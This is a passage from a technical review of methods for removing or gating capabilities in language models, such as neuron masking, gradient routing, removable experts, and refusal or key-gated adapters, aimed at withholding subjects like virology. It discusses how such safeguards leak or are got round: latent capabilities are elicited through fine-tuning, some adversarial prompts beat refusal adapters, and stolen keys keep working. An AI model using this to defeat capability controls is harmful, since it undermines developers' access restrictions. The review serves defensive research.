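He and colleagues argue that a capability is spread across many experts but concentrated in a few neurons (which they call intermediate dimensions) within them, so the expert is the wrong unit to remove. They used 128 GSM8K problems to rank all 1.35 million such neurons in Qwen1.5-MoE by Fisher importance, a measure based on how strongly the prediction error responds to small changes in a neuron's weights. Setting the top 12 neurons to zero cut the GSM8K score from 35.9% to 0.8%, while the average on three tests of factual knowledge fell only from 59.8% to 56.7%.

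Other results in the same paper suggest that deleting these few neurons damaged more than mathematics. The code score fell from 28.6% to 10.7%, and a general reasoning score from 30.7% to 23.6%. He and colleagues traced the collapse to the "attention sink", the large share of attention that many models give to the first token and that keeps long outputs stable. After the deletion, attention to that token fell by about 70% in the middle layers, and the model echoed the question or wrote garbled text. Ten maths answers still counted as correct, but only because their digits matched by coincidence.

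The knowledge tests were multiple-choice, so the model only had to pick a letter. The apparent divide between mathematics and factual knowledge may therefore largely reflect the length of the answers. A multiple-choice maths test would help separate the two explanations. For an operator, a score near zero on a task with long answers is weak evidence that the underlying knowledge has gone. The result does support He and colleagues' point about units, since deleting a whole expert could accidentally remove neurons like these.

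Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence that researchers can find the parts of a model that a subject depends on. They set to zero the 10% of neurons in each layer that scored highest for a domain. Removing the code neurons reduced scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in all six models. Removing the maths neurons reduced scores to about 1% or less on GSM8K and 7.6% or less on a harder maths test. To check whether the number of deletions caused these losses, they also removed 10% of neurons at random, much as *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) does with whole experts. Random removal never lowered a test score by more than 16 points, so the choice of neurons explains most of the loss.

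Deleting neurons chosen using one kind of text can leave a model able to use the same knowledge in another. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons for Chinese once using long-form text and once using multiple-choice questions. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the neurons chosen using long-form text lowered the score on a Chinese exam only from 84.4% to 76.8%, while deleting those chosen using multiple-choice questions lowered it to 37.4%. An operator who chose neurons using virology papers might therefore find that the model still answered virology quizzes.

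Medicine, the tested domain closest to virology, also gave a less clear result than code or maths. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, removing the medical neurons lowered the scores of five of the six models by 5 to 38 points. The sixth model had been answering "maybe" to nearly every question, and the deletion changed this answer pattern rather than its knowledge of medicine. Its score rose from 14.6% to as much as 46.4%, still below the 55.2% it would have scored by answering "yes" every time.

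Zhou and colleagues scored each reduced model only on the domain they had removed. They didn't test whether a model without its code neurons could still do maths or write an essay. It might not, because they deleted a domain's important neurons even when other domains shared them. In their overlap analysis, which used the top 6.25% of neurons for each domain, only 28–40% on average were exclusive to that domain. Some of this sharing would do no harm, because the nine groups of text included two formats of the same subject. Deleting the other shared neurons could remove capabilities besides the target.

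The two failures are hard to fix together, because an operator who finds that virology has survived will want to delete more, and each further deletion is likely to remove parts that other subjects need. Some intermediate amount of deletion may remove virology and leave nearly everything else intact, but these experiments don't identify one. To find it, researchers would have to use virology text to choose which parts to delete, then test the reduced model on virology in several formats, on neighbouring subjects and on ordinary long-form writing, and compare the results with those of a data-filtered model.

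Zhou's results make it plausible that masking neurons would come closer to that point than masking experts. But the operator would lose some of the convenience of masking experts, because the router already provides a way to switch off an expert but not an individual neuron inside it. Roland and colleagues avoid having to search for what to mask by deciding before pretraining which part of the model should learn each restricted subject.

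## Models pretrained so that one capability can be removed

To decide in advance where a model learns virology, a developer needs labels on the training text and a rule for which parts of the model may learn from each label. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) used text from eight sources, including medical papers, court opinions and Reddit comments, and gave each source its own expert in every layer. During training, the label on a medical paper sent all of its tokens to the medical expert, so training on it could change only that expert and the parts that process all text, such as the attention layers and the embeddings.

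The team then disabled one expert at a time in a small model and measured perplexity, a form of prediction error. (A perplexity of 12 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.) Without the medical expert, perplexity on medical papers rose from 12.4 to 18.6. A model retrained with no medical papers scored 21.9, so the model with the disabled expert had probably retained something from those papers. When the team disabled the expert for news or web text, the model did slightly worse on that source than a model that had never trained on it. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that most of what a model learns about a domain is stored in that domain's expert. But text from every domain also trains the attention layers and embeddings, so they warn that disabling an expert cannot guarantee that the model has forgotten the domain.

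This design, called DEMix, has trouble with rare subjects because each expert must learn ordinary language only from its own text. Roland and colleagues tested it on children's stories with four small restricted topics. On the topics it should have kept, its compute ratio was only 0.18, compared with 1 for an ordinary model. Later methods process every text with a large shared part of the model and control which weights each text can change.

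### Choosing which weights learn

During training, each weight changes according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the prediction error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, left the model's predictions alone and blocked some of the gradients. If $a$ is the output of a layer, their method replaces it with

$$a' = m \odot a + (1-m) \odot \operatorname{stop}(a)$$

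The mask $m$ holds a 0 or a 1 for each number in the output, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The stop function returns its input unchanged but blocks the gradient. The two terms always add up to $a$, so the mask doesn't change the prediction, but no gradient passes back through the parts of the layer where the mask is 0. By using one mask for virology text and another for everything else, a developer can choose which neurons learn virology.

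The team's first experiment on a language model used a single word. Whenever the 303-million-parameter model had to predict the token "California", the correction could pass through only one number in the token's vector in the middle layers. After training, the tokens most closely associated with that number included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the team had routed none of them. Routing a few labelled examples also collects related material in the same place, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

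One method adds extra neurons to a model, confines learning from the target text to those neurons, and deletes them after training. A short round of training on general text then repairs some of the damage. In a test on a model with 700 million parameters, the target text was 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". Deleting the neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on a set of biology texts and by 1.94 on general web text, so it initially harmed general capability more than biology. After the repair and retraining on two of the biology texts, the error was 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text. The removal was selective, but its lasting effect on biology was small compared with the initial damage.

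### SGTM and the Wikipedia test

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. It reserves a small slice of every layer for the target knowledge: some neurons in the feed-forward network and one or more attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The method then treats training text differently depending on its label.

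| Training text | Parts that run | Parts that the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | The whole model | Only the reserved slice |
| Labelled as general | Everything except the slice | Everything except the slice |
| Unlabelled | The whole model | The whole model |

For a text labelled as target, the training program computes gradients for all the weights, then sets the gradients outside the slice to zero so that only the slice changes. The earlier method blocked gradients at a layer's output, which also changed what other weights learned and allowed target text to update some permanent weights. For a text labelled as general, the program sets the slice to zero before the model makes its prediction, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets the slice to zero permanently.

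The team tested this by training a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. Wikipedia's own classifier labelled articles containing 3.7% of the text as biology. The team labelled a tenth of the rest as general and left the remainder unlabelled. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. They compared the result with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

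Differences in prediction error are hard to interpret, so Shilov and colleagues asked how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same error as the model with the capability removed. They call this the compute penalty. A penalty of 99% means that the ordinary model would need only 1% of the compute.

| Test text | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
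| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The general-knowledge row shows the penalty for using the method, which the paper reports as 5% in one place and 6% in another. The filtered models have negative penalties because they used the same training budget on more general text.

SGTM also seems to have removed slightly more biology than the strict filter. Shilov and colleagues expected something like this, since articles without a biology label can still contain biology, and a filtered model learns from them as usual. Scoring below a filtered model could also mean that the deletion suppressed knowledge the model still has, though SGTM did about as well as filtering in a relearning test. The difference of a few points is too small to rely on. The team estimated the penalties from a curve through four ordinary models, the smallest of which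 used about 2% of the largest one's compute, so a penalty of 99% is just outside the range they measured.

SGTM's penalty was larger on the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment, at 38% compared with the weak filter's 7%, although both methods used the same biology labels. Absorption may be partly responsible. If routing "California" also gathers Oregon and Texas, routing biology could plausibly gather some medicine, and deleting the slice would then remove medical knowledge that the developer wanted to keep.

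Access control has little point unless the full model, which approved users would get, is also good at the target subject. The main version of SGTM failed by that standard, with a compute penalty of 85% on biology even with the slice in place, perhaps because biology articles could train only a tiny part of the network. The team then tried a looser version with 256 reserved neurons per layer, in which biology text could also update the embeddings and some of the other feed-forward weights. This cut the biology penalty to 30% before removal, and it was still 88% afterwards. The full model improved because more of the permanent weights learned from biology text, which a developer who wants to withhold biology would want to avoid.

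### GRAM's core and auxiliary modules

Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which they published in July 2026, to work with the switch in either position and to handle several subjects at once. Each layer has a large core feed-forward network, $E_1$, and a small auxiliary module for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

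where $m_i$ is 1 if the operator has switched module $i$ on and 0 if not. An earlier abstract by Roland and colleagues called the modules experts, but they behave differently from experts in an ordinary MoE model. No router chooses among them, and switching one off does not send its tokens to another or change anybody else's weight in the sum. The operator simply drops a term, much as when detaching an adapter. Unlike a frozen base model, though, the core trains alongside the modules.

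Three settings control that training. The auxiliary factor determines how often the program uses text on each restricted subject. At 3, for example, it uses virology text at three times its natural share. The auxiliary spread is the probability that a batch of virology text updates the core as well as the virology module. The core robustness setting is the probability that a batch of general text runs with one randomly chosen module switched on, which trains the core to work both with and without modules.

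The auxiliary spread is the setting that matters most for withholding a capability. In the main test on dual-use subjects it was 0.5, so about half of the virology batches also trained the core. GRAM therefore fails the no-trace condition by design, and the case for it depends on showing that the trace has little effect. In a series of runs on children's stories, raising the spread from 0 to 1 raised the compute ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics the model kept and from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics. A developer has to choose how much leftover capability to accept in exchange for a better full model.

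Core robustness involves a different trade-off, between how well the model handles general stories with every module off and with one on. At 0, the model scored 0.98 with every module off but only 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never trained on general text. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it scored about 0.93 either way. At 1, the core had come to depend on an active module, and the score with every module off fell to 0.79. The team recommends values between 0.2 and 0.5.

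### Why a removed topic does not score zero

To calculate the compute ratio, Roland and colleagues record the ordinary model's prediction error on subject $i$ throughout its training and fit a curve to it:

$$L_i(s) = A_i\,(s + s_{0,i})^{-\alpha_i}$$

Here $s$ is the number of training steps, and the fit determines $A_i$, $s_{0,i}$ and $\alpha_i$. Running the curve backwards turns any prediction error $\ell$ into the number of steps at which the ordinary model would have reached it:

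$$L_i^{-1}(\ell) = \left(\frac{A_i}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha_i} - s_{0,i}$$

The compute ratio divides this number for the model under test, $M$, by the same number for the finished ordinary model, $M_{\text{BL}}$:

$$\mathrm{CR}(M, i) = \frac{L_i^{-1}\big(\ell(M,i)\big)}{L_i^{-1}\big(\ell(M_{\text{BL}},i)\big)}$$

Small differences in error can change this ratio a lot. Suppose $\alpha_i$ is 0.1 and $s_{0,i}$ is 0. A model whose error is 5% above the ordinary model's then scores $(1/1.05)^{10}$, or about 0.61. This means that an ordinary model predicted the text equally well 61% of the way through training, not that the model has kept 61% of its knowledge of the subject. The ratio also can't be compared directly with SGTM's penalties, which Shilov and colleagues calculated from finished models of different sizes.

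On stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 with the deadline module off, close to the filtered model's 0.65. The average ratios over all four restricted topics were 0.77 for GRAM and 0.78 for filtering. Neither is near zero because both models learn from other stories the grammar, the vocabulary and how a children's story usually goes, which is enough to predict most of the text well.

Removing virology from a larger GRAM model made terms such as "latency" and "viral" harder to predict in a sentence about a dormant herpes virus, but had almost no effect on the common words around them. The sentence was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how typical the pattern is. The story model's writing gives a similar impression. Given an opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home, the model wrote about a small glowing alien when its alien module was on. With the module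 off, it wrote just as fluently about tiny robots in the fields.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

Children's stories are an artificial case, so Roland and colleagues also trained models with 800 million parameters on realistic text. The general data was 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's specialised or private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total, and its own module of 49 million parameters. The general data included papers from other sciences in the same format, so that a model's skill with headings and citations would not be mistaken for knowledge of virology.

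GRAM came close to the filtered models on general text, on subjects it kept and on subjects it had removed. Switching the virology module on brought the ratio for virology to about 0.98, nearly that of the ordinary model. The team could also scale the module's output by a number between 0 and 1. Raising this number steadily increased the virology score while the score on general text stayed flat, so an operator could in principle grant partial access. It's less clear what partial access would mean in practice, since a somewhat lower prediction error does not correspond to any particular set of permitted tasks.

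GRAM mainly saves training compute. The filtered models it was compared with took five times the compute of an ordinary run, because there were five of them, one with no restricted subjects and four with one each. GRAM took the same compute as one run, after the team shortened its training slightly to offset the extra parameters. Operators can also combine GRAM's modules. Four modules give 16 combinations, and filtering would require a separate model for each. With all four modules on, the model scored about the same on virology as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with all four active.

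Capabilities can still be separated when there are more restricted topics. In the story experiments, the team raised the number of restricted topics from 4 to 20 while holding their combined share of the training text at 20%. The ratio stayed at about 0.88 on general stories and about 0.9 on kept topics. On removed topics it was between 0.65 and 0.74, and it rose modestly as the number of topics grew, probably because each module had less text to learn from.

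### The trend from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the dual-use test on seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion. At each size they kept virology and removed the other three subjects. As the models grew, the compute ratio fell on the removed subjects and held steady on general text. The filtered models showed the same trend, and GRAM's results were close to theirs.

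The team's explanation is that small models are still learning the basics of language. Nearly all of an ordinary small model's progress on nuclear physics papers comes from skills it could also learn from general text, so leaving out the physics makes little difference. A larger model has already mastered those skills, and more of its progress depends on physics itself. If this is right, small models have high ratios partly because of their size, and removal should look cleaner in the large models that companies sell.

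However, the compute ratio only compares each reduced model with an ordinary model of the same size, so a falling ratio means that the gap between the two is widening. The reduced model with 5 billion parameters may still predict nuclear physics better than the full model with 50 million, since it has learned far more from its general text. The risk of misuse depends more on what the reduced model can do than on how far it lags behind its full version.

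There is also less evidence for the largest models, because the team trained only one model per method at 2 billion and at 5 billion parameters, compared with three at smaller sizes. At 5 billion, GRAM scored unexpectedly high on virology, the subject it kept. The team attributes this to a change in how they combined gradients from different batches, which made the modules learn more efficiently. They had not lowered the auxiliary factor to compensate.

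### Incomplete labels and absorption

All of these methods need labels, and good labels are hard to get. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. A developer who filters with it loses over 8% of the training data. A less sensitive classifier would discard less data but miss more hazardous text.

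To test the effect of missing labels, Roland and colleagues hid half of them while training models with 400 million parameters. Filtering treated the unlabelled text as general text, so the filtered model trained on a lot of virology, as did the base model beneath the adapters. With GRAM, the unlabelled text ran through the core and all the modules and could update any of them. The compute ratio on the removed subjects, where lower is better, was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. On general text, GRAM scored slightly worse than filtering, at 0.96 against 0.99.

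Cloud and colleagues propose an explanation for absorption, where virology ends up in the virology module even though the rule for unlabelled text doesn't force it there. The module first learns useful features from labelled virology text. Because the module also runs on unlabelled text, these features help predict unlabelled virology text. This leaves less error, so the core receives less correction and learns less virology. This would also explain why DEMix did badly in their test with missing labels. DEMix sends unlabelled text to the general expert while the target expert is idle, so the general expert has to learn the subject itself.

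Shilov and colleagues looked for direct evidence of absorption in a model they trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to be removed. They measured how much each part of the model would change in response to new text if they applied no masks. Spanish text changed the reserved slice much more than English text did, as absorption predicts, but the two languages changed the rest of the model about equally. If absorption were the full explanation, Spanish text should presumably have had less effect there. The team suggests that the direction of the changes may matter more than their size.

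They also measured how much Spanish got into the permanent weights. Leakage is the number of Spanish tokens from which an ordinary model would learn as much, divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM model's training data:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{equivalent Spanish tokens}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens}}$$

In one run, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After removal, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which gives a leakage of about 0.7%. A filtered model has a leakage of 100% by definition, since it learns from every Spanish token the filter misses. Among models of 8 million to 64 million parameters, the larger ones leaked less at every share of unlabelled Spanish text. The largest leaked between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled.

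These figures may be too optimistic. Deleting the slice can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises its error even if it retains some ability in Spanish. The team corrects for this elsewhere in the paper by adjusting the word probabilities, but not when measuring leakage. Spanish is also easy to separate from English because the two languages share relatively few words, whereas virology has far more in common with the rest of biology.

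The half-labelled test was also easier than real use would be, because the labelled and unlabelled halves came from the same sources. Each module therefore had plenty of examples that closely resembled the text it was supposed to absorb. A real classifier would miss unusual documents, such as a laboratory protocol in the middle of a forum discussion. There is some reason for optimism, because the California experiment suggests that absorption can extend beyond exact matches, and the Wikipedia test used a real classifier that made mistakes. For the half-labelled test, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each GRAM module to about an eighth of its usual relative size, and they tested the model only with every module off. It is therefore unknown whether those modules would work well on virology for an approved user.

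### Prediction error and usable skill

The SGTM and GRAM experiments measure capability by prediction error on text. This is a reasonable proxy, because models that predict text better usually do better on tasks, but it only indirectly measures whether somebody could get help with a dangerous project. A reduced model might lose many technical terms and still give a useful outline of a procedure, or it might predict the terms well but be unable to plan anything. Shilov and colleagues explain that their models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. Roland and colleagues also report no question-answering scores for their largest model, which has 5 billion parameters.

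Companies also train their models further before release, to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. This post-training could strengthen or weaken the separation between core and modules, and Roland and colleagues do not know which. Training on conversations about vaccines, for instance, might add to the core some of the virology that pretraining had kept in the module. A developer could label and route the conversations as in pretraining, but would again need reliable labels.

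Even with perfect labels and careful post-training, a core that knows general biology might not meet the no-substitute condition. Cloud and colleagues hope gradient routing can remove a narrower set of skills than a filter could, and so keep more legitimate biology knowledge. But they don't claim it avoids the trade-off between removing a capability and keeping related ones.

It is also uncertain whether these methods would work in a commercial system. The models tested were far smaller than commercial ones, and neither SGTM nor GRAM has been tested in a modern MoE model, where a learned router might send virology tokens to ordinary experts as well as to the removable part. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, calls the results preliminary. It has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

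## Detaching adapters and separately trained experts

GRAM's core learns from some of the restricted text. A developer can avoid this by training the shared model first, freezing it, and then training each removable part on top. Freezing keeps what a part learns out of the shared weights. After a part is deleted, the capabilities that remain depend on what the shared model learned and on what the other removable parts happened to learn.

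### One expert per data owner

FlexOlmo, which Shi and colleagues released in July 2025, applies this idea to experts. They designed it for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their documents, and simulated these organisations with seven separate datasets. The team first trained an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner takes a copy and turns every feed-forward network into an MoE layer with two experts, both of which start as copies of that network. The owner freezes one of them, the public expert, along with the attention layers, and trains only the other, in these experiments for 50 billion tokens. Every new expert learns to work beside the same frozen public expert, so experts from owners who have never shared data can later run in one model.

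An ordinary router trains on everybody's data at once, which would defeat the purpose. FlexOlmo's router is a matrix with one row per expert, and each owner trains only the row for its own expert. For a token with vector $x$, the router prefers expert $i$ to the public expert when

$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x$$

Here $r_i$ is the owner's row and $r_{\text{pub}}$ is the frozen public row. The negative number $b_i$ raises the score an owner's expert needs to be selected, because training never compared that expert with the other owners' experts. The operator merges the contributions by putting the experts side by side and stacking their rows, and removes an owner's data by deleting that owner's expert and row. No remaining weight was trained on that data, so the design meets the no-trace condition.

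An optional step weakens this slightly. After merging, the operator can tune all the router's rows on public documents that resemble each owner's data, selected by a classifier trained on that data. If the operator later deletes an owner's expert, the other rows still reflect the selection, though the trace is very faint. An operator who wants no trace can skip the step, which raised the average score only from 46.7 to 47.8 in a test with four experts.

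### What remains after an expert is deleted

Shi and colleagues tested removal by deleting the news expert from a model with eight experts. The model got worse at writing news articles and changed little on unrelated tasks. But deleting the expert would not withhold news writing, because the public model already scored 76.0 on that test, even though its training text left out news articles. The full FlexOlmo model scored 80.7, so even a drop to the public model's level would be less than five points.

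The programming scores raise a different problem. Starting from the public model, Shi and colleagues trained separate models on code, maths and educational text, and compared them with a FlexOlmo model that combined those three sources with the public data.

| Model | Programming tests | Maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 1.0 | 8.1 |
| Trained further on code | 22.4 | 6.0 |
| Trained further on maths | 18.1 | 50.4 |
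| Trained further on educational text | 4.3 | 13.1 |
| FlexOlmo with all four experts | 17.3 | 50.7 |

The public model can hardly program, so nearly all the skill comes from the later training. Training on code adds 21.4 points, but training on maths adds 17.1, or 80% as much, possibly because maths pages and problem sets often contain short programs. Deleting only the code expert could therefore leave most of FlexOlmo's programming skill intact.

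This is an inference, since the removal test covered only the news expert. The maths and code scores come from complete models in which every weight could change, and a maths expert trained beside frozen parts might have learned less programming. The router might also send code to the public expert instead of the maths expert. If the inference is right, an operator who wanted to withhold programming would have to delete the maths expert as well, and the maths score would probably fall from 50.7 towards the public model's 8.1. Deleting only the code expert would preserve the guarantee about data but leave the model able to write programs.

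A more capable shared model would make this worse. In a later experiment, Shi and colleagues started from a model trained on 4 trillion tokens, which scored 8.7 on the programming tests before they added any experts.

They also checked whether a user could extract an owner's documents while the owner's expert was still running. They took 10,000 documents from the maths dataset, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and sampled ten continuations. A document counted as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The rate was 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the maths expert and 1.6% for the separate maths model. It was 0.1% for the public model, which had never trained on these documents but could complete some predictable passages. Deleting the maths expert should lower FlexOlmo's rate to about that level. A low extraction rate is reassuring about privacy, but it doesn't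 measure skill. The FlexOlmo model in the table scores 50.7 on maths tests, even though this kind of extraction would presumably recover very few of the documents that taught it.

### Adapters as access control

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier design, used LoRA adapters in much the same way. An organisation divides its documents by who may read them and trains one adapter on each group, on top of a frozen base model. When a user sends a query, a retrieval system ranks the adapters by how well their documents match it, skipping any the user may not access. In the paper's example, a cardiologist and a hospital finance officer both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer draws on patient records, and the finance officer's draws on payroll and supply costs.

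The team tested access control on pages from 21 websites, treating each site as a separate access group. They split every page in half and measured the model's perplexity on the second half, given the first. In another test, they deleted some pages from an adapter's training data, retrained the adapter on the rest, and measured its perplexity on the deleted pages.

| Base model | All adapters available | Matching adapter withheld | Matching adapter retrained without the pages |
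|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 13.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 25.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 15.4 |

Withholding the matching adapter raised Llama-2's perplexity from 2.4 to 15.2. Most of that increase is probably due to the loss of memorised text, because the adapters had trained on the tested pages ten times. An adapter retrained on the same website without the deleted pages had a perplexity of 11.9 on those pages, much closer to 15.2 than to 2.4. The comparison is rough because the two tests selected adapters differently, but it suggests that learning a site's subject and style helps only a little on this test compared with memorising the page.

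When the matching adapter was unavailable in the experiment, the system used the best adapter from another site rather than the base model alone, so some of the rise in perplexity may come from an unsuitable adapter. This could explain Gemma's 68.0. Fleshman and colleagues measured only how well the models completed documents, not how well they answered questions about the pages, so a user without the adapter might still get the same facts, worded differently. They also ran no relearning test. The pages came from public websites, so the base models may already have been trained on some of them. Such overlap would matter a lot for virology papers on the open web, but little for a hospital's private records, which no base model should have seen.

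### Adapters on a filtered base model

Roland and colleagues dealt with the last of these problems when they tested adapters as an alternative to GRAM. They trained a base model without the four restricted subjects, froze it, and then trained one adapter for each subject. They mixed some general text into each adapter's training data so that the adapter would not damage the model's other abilities. Training the base model and all the adapters took as much compute in total as one ordinary training run.

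From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the adapters performed about as well as separately trained, data-filtered models on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. The match on removed subjects follows from the design, since the base model is itself data-filtered. The more informative result is for approved users, for whom a virology adapter added at the end was nearly as good as including virology in pretraining.

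These conditions favoured adapters, because each learned from only a small amount of text in a single short phase of training. The adapters were also fairly large. In the tests across model sizes, each had 10% as many parameters as the base model's feed-forward layers.

### Attaching several adapters at once

A biosecurity researcher might need both virology and cybersecurity. The obvious solution is to attach both adapters and add their outputs, which gives

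$$Wx + B_1A_1x + B_2A_2x$$

for each weight matrix $W$. But each adapter trained while the other was absent. It learned to correct the output of the base model alone, and the other adapter now changes that output as well.

When Roland and colleagues attached all four adapters, the model did worse in every category, including virology, than with the virology adapter alone. GRAM's modules did not have this problem. Fleshman and colleagues saw a much larger drop in performance when they averaged the three best-matching adapters instead of using only the best one. Llama-2's perplexity rose from 2.4 to 25.8, worse than the 15.2 it reached when the right adapter was withheld. Gemma's rose from 3.1 to 1,456, so the combined model was practically useless. A user permitted to use three adapters could therefore get a worse model than a user permitted to use none of the relevant ones.

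An operator could avoid adding adapters together by training a separate one for each permitted combination. Covering every combination of two or more subjects would take 11 more adapters with four subjects and 1,013 with ten. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *PERMIT*, saying that using a separate adapter for each domain scales poorly as roles and permission levels multiply. The objection seems weaker if most users need only one restricted subject.

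### When the base model already knows the subject

Developers usually start with a base model trained on a large part of the public web, without careful filtering to remove virology. An adapter trained on virology papers might teach this model facts and methods it had never learned. It might instead make the model use knowledge it already had, which researchers call elicitation, for instance by getting it to answer in the right format and at an expert level. Detaching the adapter withholds what the adapter taught, but knowledge that it only elicited is still in the base model.

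In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement they were looking for. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. That is too little to store a technical subject, so most of what the models gained must already have been in the frozen weights. Even a rank-16 adapter for a single large weight matrix has over a thousand times as many parameters. An adapter's size therefore doesn't indicate how much knowledge it added.

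Suppose a base model answers 40% of a set of virology questions correctly, and 60% with an adapter trained on virology papers, so the adapter seems to account for 20 points. If a little training on questions from other subjects, which teaches no virology, raises the base model to 55%, only 5 of those 20 points depended on the virology papers. Detaching the adapter withholds only those 5 points from anyone able to draw out the other 15. An operator who compared only the first two scores would overestimate this protection by a factor of four.

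*Bits That Count* (2026) proposes a more general way to distinguish eliciting a capability from teaching a new one, based on how much generalisable information a model learns during training. When training elicits a capability, a few bits from a single example can be enough for the model to reach a large fraction of its best performance. A developer could presumably use such a measure to decide whether an adapter is worth restricting. If most of the adapter's benefit appears after a handful of training examples, the base model probably has the skill already, and the developer would need to filter the base model too.

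A base model that answers some virology questions badly may still have the capability that detaching the adapter was meant to withhold. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) points out that people have repeatedly elicited previously unknown capabilities from models, sometimes long after release. How much is withheld also depends on the user's access. Detaching the same adapter may withhold a useful amount from a user who can only send prompts, but almost nothing from one with hosted fine-tuning.

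### Adapters that make a model refuse

The refusal adapters mentioned earlier block a capability that stays in the base model. He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in *LOCKET*, designed them for companies that want to sell chatbot features separately. If a customer has not paid for maths, the company attaches a maths-refusal adapter before the session begins. The team trained each adapter to prefer a fixed refusal sentence to the correct answer, even when they altered the model's internal activations to make an answer as likely as possible.

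Adding these adapters together caused trouble too. When a customer had several locked features, the combined adapters made the model reply "Sorry, sorry" to every prompt, including prompts about features the customer had bought. He and colleagues fixed this by limiting the strength of the combined adapter in each layer:

$$\Delta W' = \Delta W \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau \max_i \lVert \Delta W_i \rVert}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert}\right)$$

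Here $\Delta W$ is the sum of the individual adapters' changes $\Delta W_i$, and the norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any input. With $\tau$ at 0.8, for example, the combined adapter is at most 80% as strong as the strongest single adapter. In the model used to illustrate this, that setting preserved both the refusals and performance on the unlocked feature.

Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, scores on the locked features fell to zero. The locked models answered adversarial prompts without refusing in at most 5% of cases, compared with up to 97% for a password lock. Scores on unlocked features fell by at most 7 points, mostly because features overlapped. Locking a general-knowledge exam on Llama-3, for example, lowered its maths score from 28% to 22% because the exam includes maths questions.

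The system protects against customers who send prompts to a hosted model, and it has no password for them to share. It isn't meant to protect against anyone who has the weights. Its errors also go in the opposite direction from those of a capability adapter. If a virology-refusal adapter fails to load, the user gets all of the model's virology, whereas a virology adapter that fails to load leaves the user with less. If 5% of adversarial prompts succeed, a company might lose a few maths subscriptions, but that rate would be much harder to accept for help with a dangerous pathogen.

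### Adapters that need a key

Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, describe an unrelated system also called LOCKET. An organisation trains one adapter on its private documents and another on a version of them with names, addresses and other personal details hidden. An authorised request begins with a secret token, which causes a small router to load the first adapter. Any other request gets the second.

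The router chooses an adapter using only the model's internal state at the position of the secret token. In these models, attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, so nothing the user writes after the secret token can change which adapter loads. A password lock also puts a credential in the prompt, but this design is stronger because the adapter that learned the personal details doesn't run without the token. In the team's tests, the router always selected the right adapter.

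This design protects personal data from people who query the model without a key. Shaaban and Elmahallawy exclude misuse by authorised users, and a stolen key works until the organisation revokes it. The design suits personal data because a document often remains useful with the names hidden. It would be harder to apply to virology, where the methods are the sensitive part and hiding them would leave little for an ordinary user to learn.

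### Private capabilities in published weights

Both systems assume that the provider runs the model. El Feghali and colleagues instead designed a secret key for models whose weights are published. The key rearranges some of the weights to unlock a private capability.

The team has to plan for the rearrangement from the start of training. During pretraining, the model processes public text in both arrangements. The team updates the fixed weights in both but the movable weights only in the secret one, so the public model learns to depend mainly on the fixed weights. The team then freezes the fixed weights and trains the movable ones on private data in the secret arrangement, with a penalty for changing the public model's predictions. Running the secret arrangement on only one step in twenty kept the additional pretraining compute to about 5%.

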